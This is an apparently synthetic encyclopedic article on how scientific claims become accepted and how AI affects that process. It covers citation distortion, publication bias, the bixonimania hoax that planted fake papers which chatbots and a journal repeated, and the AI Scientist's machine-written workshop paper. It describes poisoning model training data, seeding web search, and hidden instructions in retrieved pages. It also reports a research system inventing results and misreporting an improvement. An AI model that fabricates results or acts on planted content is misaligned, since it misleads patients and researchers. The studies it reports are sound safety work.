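# AI in the process by which scientific claims become settled

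## How a scientific claim becomes settled

A scientific claim is settled when researchers in a field use it as a premise without arguing for it again. That HIV causes AIDS is settled in this sense, although a few scientists still deny it. The term describes how a community treats a claim, so a settled claim can turn out to be false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but later research showed that a bacterium caused most of them.

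A scientific claim becomes settled through a series of social checks: moderation, peer review, citation, replication, the pooling of evidence and finally general acceptance. No single experiment or official settles it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part at every stage. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots and research agents, write papers, supply references, review manuscripts and summarise evidence. In mathematics they also produce proofs that software can check. How much this matters depends on what each stage checked before AI was involved, which is less than outsiders tend to suppose.

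### From manuscript to textbook

Suppose a hospital team runs a trial, finds that a cheap allergy drug prevents migraine attacks, and writes a manuscript. Its first readers are its authors, and none of them can check all of it. The neurologist who met the patients may not follow the statistics, and the statistician never met the patients.

The team may post the manuscript on a public server as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before peer review. It first goes through moderation, a light screening in which moderators check whether the document looks like research and belongs in the category the team chose. They don't assess whether the drug works.

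The next step is peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without a full review (a desk rejection). Otherwise, a few specialists judge whether the methods are competent and the result is original and significant. They work almost entirely from the authors' account. Reviewers of the migraine trial can see whether the sample was large enough and whether the conclusion follows from the tables, but they rarely see the raw data, so they have to trust that the patients existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) describes a 2013 literature review by Carole Lee and three colleagues, who wanted journal editors to do much more to make authors hand over their data. Lee's group also documented poor agreement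 between reviewers of the same work, and biases connected with prestige, nationality and language.

Publication means that a paper got through this. If fraud or serious error comes to light later, the journal can retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it, but that can take a long time. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 report of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism was retracted twelve years after it was published.

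Other authors now begin to cite the migraine trial. In principle each citation is a small check, since the citing author has presumably read the paper and judged it reliable enough to cite. Hardly anyone verifies that the author did so. A citation can misdescribe the paper it points to, or point to a paper that nobody wrote (a non-existent reference, usually invented by an LLM).

Replication is the first step at which anyone checks a claim against something other than the original paper. For example, a second team gives the same drug to new patients and observes the results. Scientists repeat only some results and accept many on trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although popular accounts of science put great weight on replication. Scientists also have to take reports of failed replications on trust. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his collaborators have shown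 that researchers seldom attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature.

If enough trials accumulate, somebody writes a systematic review, a study that collects and weighs all the evidence on a question by a stated method. These reviewers can notice that trials disagree, or that the weak ones report the largest effects. They assume that the reported studies took place and that the studies they can find are a fair sample of those people ran. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or mass-produced manuscripts or places on their author lists, exploit the first assumption.

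Finally, a guideline committee recommends the drug and a textbook author writes a sentence about it. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, call this last change of status canonisation. They list its signs: researchers take the claim for granted in new papers, journals lose interest in studies that only confirm it, and reviews and textbooks present it without rival hypotheses. After that, few people have any reason to read the original trial report.

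The chain works better than it sounds when the checks are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated, so one can catch what another misses. Nissen and colleagues give an example from the early 2000s, when biologists working with fruit-fly cells claimed that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes, by slicing double-stranded RNA into short pieces. No single experiment could establish so broad a claim, so laboratories tested parts of it separately in yeast, worms, plants, mice and humans, using biochemistry, genome analysis and mathematical modelling. A quirk of fruit-fly cells would not have shown up again in a plant. Mathematics has a further check that biology lacks, because software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

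### Why agreement might be evidence of truth

Because so much of the chain rests on trust, its results need some defence. The best-known comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942 described a set of norms that hold the scientific community together. One was organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in and to scrutinise every claim, whoever made it. Merton located this scepticism in the institution, so individual scientists can be as credulous or vain as anyone else, provided that their colleagues have reason to look for faults in their work.

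The philosopher David Hull later argued that the reward structure of science keeps reports honest, because scientists depend on their reputations and cheating destroys a reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if cheats expect to get caught. Where detection is unlikely, the same desire for credit is a reason to cheat. Hull's argument therefore needs an estimate of how often fabrication is detected, and the rarity of replication suggests that detection may be rare too.

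Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied the process in an ethnography of Roger Guillemin's neuroendocrinology laboratory at the Salk Institute. They traced how statements lost their qualifiers. "Guillemin's group suggests that the substance may have this structure" becomes "the substance has this structure", with a reference. Later papers drop the reference, and finally nobody writes the sentence because every reader knows it. On this account, a fact is a statement whose author and circumstances are no longer visible. The account describes the process very well, but it doesn't help distinguish claims that deserved to lose their qualifiers from claims that did not, and Latour and Woolgar would not have wanted it to. Latour came to regard philosophers' analyses of evidence and truth as irrelevant to understanding scientific knowledge.

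John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists cannot simply trust one another less. In a large particle-physics experiment, each specialist contributes something the others are not competent to evaluate, and the result rests on evidence that no participant fully understands. Either the group knows the result although no member does, or each member knows it vicariously, without possessing the evidence. Hardwig disliked both options, but under either, scientists depend on one another, which leaves the question of when their trust is well placed.

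Helen Longino argues that whether a scientific claim becomes settled depends on how a community handles criticism. Data alone never single out one hypothesis, she argues, because background assumptions connect the two. People who share an assumption have trouble noticing it, so the only check is criticism from people who do not share it. Longino asks four things of a community: venues for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, public standards, and equal intellectual authority among members, which they can lose by refusing to engage. The second is probably the hardest to meet. A journal that prints critical letters provides only a venue if nobody answers them.

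Most people, and most scientists outside their own field, can see only that the experts agree on a claim. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that they may infer from this agreement that the claim is true when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. The competing explanations are luck, a common error or bias, and a united front. Miller takes an example of a united front from the historian John Beatty. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a consensus report on the dangers of atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

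Miller sets three conditions for ruling out such explanations. The parties must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The consensus must rest on varied lines of evidence that all appear to support the same conclusion. And the people who share it must be socially diverse.

Diverse people matter as well as diverse evidence because people with a shared interest can produce evidence that looks varied. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. If it emerged that tobacco companies had funded all of this research, knowledge would no longer be the best explanation for the consensus.

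The conditions grew out of a dispute about independence. Alvin Goldman had observed that if a thousand followers repeat what their guru tells them, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Aviezer Tucker extended this to groups, arguing that if a large and mixed community agrees without coercion, and no shared interest or bias explains it, its members probably know something. Miller thinks this too optimistic, because quite different pressures can push a community toward the same view, as they did in the history of ulcers. An influential paper of 1954 seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies were selling patients antacids year after year and had little interest in a single course of antibiotics.

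Miller presents his test as fallible, with conditions that communities meet to varying degrees. One weakness is that he requires the lines of evidence only to *appear* to agree, which is sensible, because no neutral method can establish that they really do. Anyone who could easily produce evidence that looks varied could meet that condition without running an experiment. The test would then depend largely on its third condition.

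### Accepted without good evidence

Long before LLMs, a weak claim could pass through the chain and become accepted without anyone fabricating anything. The most careful case study, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations used to support their statements about it.

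Ten of the papers mattered most because they contained the primary data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the neglect followed a paper's content and not its authors. One of those two papers was never cited by the laboratory itself, which made 104 citations to other primary data on the subject.

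Review articles also helped establish the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. None of the four contained new data on the question. He also found that later papers dropped qualifiers. One paper had proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations supporting this point about timing, nine led to papers that did not mention timing. Greenberg found the same citation practices in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

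This is the process Latour and Woolgar described, but without the evidence that was supposed to accompany it. Greenberg also tested his explanation by simulating a network in which every author who supported the belief also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He did not test experimentally whether the belief is true, and he could not tell whether authors deliberately omitted the critical data or did not know about them. Many may never have heard of the data, since no review mentioned them.

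The pattern recurs outside that one disease, which alone would be little evidence about science in general. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same kind of analysis for surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Across a network of 72 papers, supporters of the surgery cited one another heavily, and only two cited the article that questioned whether it helps. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to familiar figures on irrigation's share of the world's food and water. It traces citations through 2,926 documents and counts how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source or does not contain the claim.

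Greenberg's authors had the critical papers within reach and did not cite them. Often such papers do not exist, because nobody published them. Latour once compared a scientific claim to a rugby ball that opposing teams push towards fact or falsehood, and Nissen and colleagues turned the comparison into a mathematical model. Researchers test a claim again and again, and the community revises its belief after each published result. The model tracks that belief as log odds, the logarithm of the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. If tests have a false-positive rate α and a false-negative rate β, then

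- a published positive result adds ln((1 − β)/α);
- a published negative result adds ln(β/(1 − α)), which is a negative number.

The community's belief in a claim moves up and down until it crosses either an upper threshold, where the community accepts the claim as fact, or a lower one, where the community drops it. Readers in the model apply the rules of probability perfectly. Their only mistake is to treat the published results as all the results.

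That mistake is enough to raise belief in a false claim. With a false-positive rate (α) of 5% and a false-negative rate (β) of 20%, a positive result adds 2.77 to the log-odds that the claim is true, and a negative one subtracts 1.56. A hundred tests of a false claim will yield about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. If every positive result is published but only one negative in twenty is, readers see 5 positives and 4.75 negatives. The average published study then raises the log-odds of the false claim by about 0.66, so belief in it tends to grow as more studies are published.

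The tipping point depends on the error rates. With a 5% false-positive rate, a 40% false-negative rate and a community that insists on 99.9% confidence, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim will probably become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to reach print. For comparison, they cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Companies and researchers had published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, and only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. (Another five negative trials appeared in print dressed up as positive.)

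In the model, demanding stronger evidence often fails to stop false claims from becoming accepted. If the average published result pushes belief the wrong way, a higher threshold only delays the wrong conclusion. Dubious statistical practices make the problem worse. If the true false-positive rate is 25% while papers report 5%, a false claim can become accepted even when journals publish every negative result.

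In the model, true claims nearly always gain acceptance. False claims are much less likely to gain it if negative results become easier to publish as a claim becomes more widely accepted. This does seem to happen, because a study that contradicts an established theory is newsworthy. The model describes a single idealised claim, so its thresholds are not measurements of any field, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures.

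### What two positive results are worth

The same arithmetic shows the effect of fabrication. In this illustrative example, a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Studies have 80% power (they detect a true effect 80% of the time) and a 5% false-positive rate, and two independent studies both report a positive result. The comparison is between an honest literature and one in which 30% of reports on the question are fabricated, all of them positive. The 30% figure is not an estimate for any real field.

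| | All reports genuine | 30% of reports fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive report if the claim is true | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86 |
| Chance of a positive report if the claim is false | 0.05 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335 |
| Factor by which one positive report multiplies the odds | 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 | 0.86 / 0.335 ≈ 2.57 |
| Odds after two positive reports | 1/9 × 16 × 16 ≈ 28.4 | 1/9 × 2.57 × 2.57 ≈ 0.73 |
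| Probability that the claim is true | 28.4 / 29.4 ≈ 97% | 0.73 / 1.73 ≈ 42% |

Fabrication does nearly all its damage by making positive reports of false claims almost seven times as common (second row). It barely changes how often true claims get positive reports. A reader who knew about the fabrication would need six consecutive positive reports to reach the confidence that two used to justify.

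A reader who does not know this still believes the figure is 97%. The reader could not discover the mistake from the two papers, because a competent fabrication has the same sample sizes and significance levels as a real study.

Nobody fabricates negative reports in this example, so they keep their full weight as evidence. One negative result after the two positives would lower the informed reader's confidence from 42% to about 13%. The uninformed reader's confidence would fall from 97% to about 86%, and that reader would probably still consider the claim close to settled.

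The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. If the second report repeats the first team's data, it adds no evidence, and the justified figure is 64% even in an honest literature. The same problem arises in Goldman's guru example. Greenberg suspected similar duplication in the case he studied. Two of the four supportive papers probably reported mostly the same data, and neither cited the other.

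### How much of the literature AI has touched

The share of papers written with AI is a different measure from the 30% in this example, and it is far higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, preprint, August 2026) analyses almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. It estimates that 19% of those from 2023 show signs of LLM help somewhere in the main text, rising to 77% for 2025 as a whole and 89% for December 2025.

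The method estimates LLM use across the literature but cannot show whether an LLM was used on any single paper. It relies on 379 words that suddenly became more common after chatbots arrived, some as ordinary as "these". From the 2018 to 2022 trend, the researchers expected "these" to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract written or edited with an LLM contained the word, LLMs must have been used on at least a quarter of abstracts to produce that excess (0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25). Combining many such words gives a tighter estimate. The method's weak point is the projected trend, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it themselves, while others now avoid words associated with chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are small compared with direct editing. In a publisher's survey from mid-2025, over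 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance, which is consistent with that view.

The estimate cannot separate a corrected paragraph from an invented study. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote with help from a model, and AI-generated text is text that a model wrote entirely. Much of the 89% looks AI-assisted, and a good deal of it looks like help with language. The estimate for 2025 was 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere, with South Korea at 85% and the United Kingdom at 28%. In passages of equal length, the researchers found signs of LLM use about twice as often in discussion sections as in methods sections, where authors describe what they did.

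A model used for writing assistance can insert a false reference or attribute a finding to the wrong paper, and an author in a hurry may not correct it. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, raise the more speculative concern that as people reuse machine-written wording, its origin becomes harder to see and readers become less vigilant about it. Fluent technical prose also used to be modest evidence of effort, but it no longer is.

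But the evidence that the allergy drug prevents migraine comes from what happened to the patients. If the trial took place and the paper reports it accurately, a positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16, whether the neurologist or a chatbot wrote the paper. If the trial was invented and would have been reported as positive whether or not the drug works, the result leaves the odds unchanged, even if a person wrote the whole paper.

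## An invented eye disease that chatbots and a journal took for real

In the spring of 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink, and published an invented trial about it online. She taught medical and psychology students how LLMs work, and few of them knew where the models' information came from, so she wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat the invention. They did, and before the end of the year three researchers in India had cited it in a peer-reviewed journal.

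### The planted papers

The name was meant as a warning, because mania is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts on Medium and then two papers on a preprint server. The earliest post dates from 16 March 2024.

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. Its lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that translates roughly as "the lying loser". The paper describes software that diagnoses the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, and puts the prevalence at about 1 in 90,000. The results section calls this an impressive feat, "as this entire paper is made up". The paper lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder and thanks a professor at Starfleet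 Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial in which fifty people spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp. After four weeks, the pigment around their eyes had increased by 15%, against less than 2% in the control group. This preprint has fewer jokes than the other one. Its methods section mentions "fifty made-up individuals" and it again names Sideshow Bob as a funder, but it doesn't include the sentence saying that the entire paper is made up. The difference matters because the Indian researchers cited the May preprint, and press accounts tend to confuse the two.

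Neither abstract discloses that the disease is invented, so a reader who stopped there would have needed some expertise to see the problem. Both abstracts place blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The May abstract also mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. Further down, a statistician would have noticed a problem in the table of baseline characteristics. Before the trial began, the exposed group rated the pinkness of their eyelids at 7 out of 10 and the controls rated theirs at 4, a gap that real randomisation would almost never produce.

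The server's moderators approved both papers, which looked like research at a glance. Approval took ten days for the April preprint and at most two for the May one. The server lists *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* under artificial intelligence, so perhaps nobody with medical training looked at it.

### How the word reached the chatbots

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Perplexity, a search service that writes its answers with an LLM, put its prevalence at 1 in 90,000, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026).

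Some of these answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the disease came up late, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. If she described pink eyelids, a chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It would move on to hyperpigmentation, and eventually to bixonimania, only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

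A web page can get into such an answer through training or live search. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that archives web pages. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, puts the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes. Training adjusts a model until it predicts such text well, and what the model has learned then stays fixed until the developer trains it again, often months later. In live search, the chatbot searches the web and copies what it finds into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from that. A page can turn up in an answer this way within hours, even if it wasn't in the training data.

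The dates suggest that Perplexity, at least, got its answer from search. *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, Heilig's guest essay for the library of the Medical University of Vienna, dates that answer to 27 April 2024, one day after the first preprint went online, which is too soon for a new model to have been trained on it and released.

Other answers may be older than either preprint. Smithsonian magazine gives only the month, April, for the Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT answers, and neither preprint was public for the first 25 days of that month. Any answer from those days that repeated the team's details must have drawn on the blog posts. One post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", so even Perplexity's figure could have come from it. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blog posts to be too few to matter and was surprised when chatbots picked them up. If the posts were the source, some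 chatbots would have described the disease even if the server's moderators had rejected both papers.

Misinformation in a model's training data is also a risk, but it probably takes more text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard tests did not change. For a model trained on a trillion words, that share is ten million words, and Osmanovic Thunström's team had planted a few thousand. Alber's team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A filter of this kind should work well against bixonimania, which no medical database contained,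 but it would also flag a real disease too new to be in the database.

Misleading a chatbot through search took far less text because nobody outside the team had used the word "bixonimania", so a search for it found the planted pages and nothing to contradict them. Two false papers about asthma would have to compete with an enormous body of genuine research. Attackers can also exploit search by hiding instructions to the model in a page that it will retrieve. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data for chatbots that retrieve documents.

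### Into a journal and back

In November 2024 *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, published a study of dark circles under the eyes, which doctors call periorbital melanosis or POM. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) covered 250 patients at a hospital in Mullana, India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones. In discussing why screens might matter, the paper states that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism is under way. It cites the May preprint.

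That preprint had only called for further research, but the citing paper described the research as already under way. Greenberg found that claims changed in the same way as they were cited in the literature on muscle disease.

An author could easily pick up such a reference by asking a chatbot what connects screens with dark circles, getting a fluent sentence with a link, and pasting both into the manuscript. A reviewer who clicks on the link sees a real page with a title that fits the sentence, so a check that would catch a citation to a nonexistent paper doesn't catch this one. Once the journal publishes the article, the next chatbot to search for the word finds a peer-reviewed source for it. Someone checking the claim could then count a preprint, a journal article and a chatbot's answer in its favour, although all three go back to one team in Gothenburg. These sources are no more independent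 than the followers of Goldman's guru, but here the people repeating the claim don't know that they are following anyone.

Osmanovic Thunström thinks this loop did occur, and that the *Cureus* article strengthened the chatbots' tendency to treat the disease as real. She may be right, but her account does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the article. Nor has anyone shown that a chatbot supplied the reference. The preprint also appeared on Google Scholar, as Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* notes, so an author searching there for blue light and eyelid pigmentation could have found it without AI. The sentence citing the preprint makes it very likely that its authors had not read past the abstract, and that the journal's reviewers had not opened the reference.

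The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after it was published. *Retraction* (2026) cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The editorial staff no longer had confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work. The authors disagreed with the decision, understandably, since deleting the sentence would not have changed any measurements. But an editor who learns that authors cite papers they have not read has some reason to doubt the rest of their work.

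The papers had been public for almost two years when Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* on 7 April, under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". Three days later the server replaced the May preprint with a notice, *Withdrawn: Bixonimania*, which cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". Upworthy reports that Osmanovic Thunström had decided to take the papers down herself.

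### Would the chatbots have made it up anyway?

If a user mentions a disease that appears nowhere on the web, a chatbot can still describe it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured this tendency in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent blood test or syndrome, and gave them to six models. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it. When the researchers told the models to use only validated clinical information and to admit uncertainty, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%.

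So not every answer about bixonimania can be attributed to the planted papers. A model might well describe any unfamiliar medical word as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, as Copilot did. The blue light and the figure of 1 in 90,000 probably did come from the papers, because a model is unlikely to have produced that figure by chance. A control, such as a second invented disease with no web pages, would have helped, but Osmanovic Thunström does not mention one.

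Omar's group followed this with a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, which tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, all containing false medical information. (The researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gave the figures as nine models and over a million prompts in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*) According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the falsehoods came from three kinds of text: discussions on forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation, and 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked.

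The models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time when it appeared in discharge notes, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. The rate was about 9% for casually worded claims, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. One false claim they accepted was that drinking cold milk every day treats bleeding from the oesophagus.

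Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The bixonimania papers fit that conclusion, since they keep a dry clinical tone between the jokes. But style is probably not the whole explanation. Myths on social media are often old, so a model's training data may have included refutations of them, whereas the team wrote the false recommendations in the discharge notes specially for the study.

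### Replies, and the objection to planting papers

A Google spokesperson told the press that the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals about medical matters. OpenAI said that its chatbot had improved. Google's defence has some merit, since Gemini's answer about bixonimania did tell people to see an ophthalmologist, who would presumably have diagnosed conjunctivitis or found nothing wrong. But the advice doesn't help an author looking for a reference to cite.

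It is hard to tell from this case whether newer models would do better. In April 2026 La Nación reported that Copilot now described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and that Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both answers are more cautious than those of 2024 but still wrong. After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to identify the disease as a hoax, but by then many web pages did too, including a Wikipedia article, and a chatbot with a search tool could simply repeat them. Testing the models of late 2026 in the same way would therefore require a new invented disease and new fake papers.

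Many researchers would object to repeating the experiment, because false papers can mislead patients and contaminate the record that other scientists rely on. Osmanovic Thunström says she consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk low. She also worked with an ethics adviser and chose a mild condition. In *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI failures, nevertheless classed the case as an incident that caused harm. The entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, identifies no one who was harmed. According to the headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on a website for nurses, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the answers Osmanovic Thunström describes were responses to her own questions.

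The jokes Osmanovic Thunström included as a safeguard protected only people who read the papers, and her experiment was about what happens when nobody does. It most clearly harmed the three researchers in Mullana, who never agreed to take part and lost a publication based on 250 real patients, though they could have prevented this by reading their source. Omar's method avoids this problem because an invented term in a prompt adds nothing to the literature. But it tests only the model, while Osmanovic Thunström's papers also got past a preprint server and a journal's reviewers.

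## The AI Scientist: a machine-written paper that passed workshop review

The paper that cited bixonimania was at least based on 250 patients whom people had examined. In early 2025 a computer system came up with the idea for a paper, ran the experiments and wrote every sentence. Human reviewers then scored the paper high enough for acceptance at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

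The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed the AI Scientist with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the AI Scientist. The system does research on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers, so it needs no laboratory or patients.

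### How the system produces a paper

A person gives the AI Scientist a broad topic, and the system uses existing LLMs to do everything else. An LLM first proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.

The system then runs experiments. An early version modified working code that people supplied. The version in the workshop test writes its own code and explores many variants in a branching tree. If a script crashes, or a model that can read images finds its graphs unclear, the system marks that experiment as faulty. It then repairs faulty experiments or extends the successful ones that an LLM judges most promising.

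The system runs this search four times: to get a basic version working, to tune its settings, to carry out the main experiments, and to remove components one by one to see which matter. Repeatedly picking the most promising result tends to favour lucky ones. The system averages repeat runs with different random starting values, which gives some protection against this.

An LLM then writes the manuscript from the notes and graphs. It searches Semantic Scholar again, in up to 20 rounds, and writes a justification for each work it cites. Another component, the Automated Reviewer, then scores the manuscript. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

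### The test at ICLR 2025

The team tested the system at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is one of the three leading conferences in machine learning, a field where conferences do much of what journals do elsewhere. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed in advance to receive three AI-generated papers, and a university ethics board approved the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing such papers.

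People chose the three manuscripts but did not edit them. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), an extended version of the article, the team began with 161 ideas. For the paper that passed review, they took one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiment and one of 24 drafts. They dropped ideas that did not suit the workshop, code that failed or did not test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures.

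The success rate of one in three applies to papers that experts had already screened. The experts also checked whether the code matched the hypothesis, which reviewers hardly ever do. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones.

The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant "marginally above acceptance threshold". Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell short. The team had promised to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether and how to publish such work. It did so, and the organisers never made a final decision on the successful paper. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could still have rejected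 it, though according to Lu and colleagues the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

Workshops are much easier to get into than the conferences that host them. They exist for preliminary work, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. It also welcomed negative results like those the paper reported. The team reviewed its own three papers by the main conference's standards and concluded that none deserved acceptance there.

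### What the reviewers missed

The paper is about making a neural network better at arithmetic expressions it has not seen before. The method adds a training penalty for large jumps between the network's representations of successive symbols. The penalty did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

When the team read the code, it found that about 57% of the test questions also appeared in the training data, because the system had drawn both sets at random and never checked for duplicates. The penalty may well be useless, but the experiment was a poor test of it, since a network can answer repeated questions from memory. If the penalty had raised accuracy on new questions by 10 percentage points and left accuracy on repeated ones unchanged, the test would have shown a gain of only 4.3 points, which is easier to miss.

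The reviewers could not realistically have discovered this from the manuscript, but another flaw was visible in the text. The team noted that the wording could mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's internal state, when it applied to the input representations. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when describing the method. One of the two who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level that, as the form defines it, means the reviewer "quite likely" did not understand central parts of the paper. The paper also credited the LSTM, the type of network it studied, to a 2016 work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

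Lu and colleagues do not report a similar audit of the other 40 submissions, so readers cannot tell whether the machine's paper was sloppier than the others. They do list worse failures in other papers by the system. It sometimes invented whole results, and in one paper it described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take the findings at face value.

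### A reviewer that is also a model

The team built the Automated Reviewer because people could not grade hundreds of machine-written papers. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to write five reviews of a manuscript and combine them into a decision. The team checked those decisions against ICLR's real ones. For a human benchmark, it used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

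| | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2017–2024) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (chance = 50%) | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

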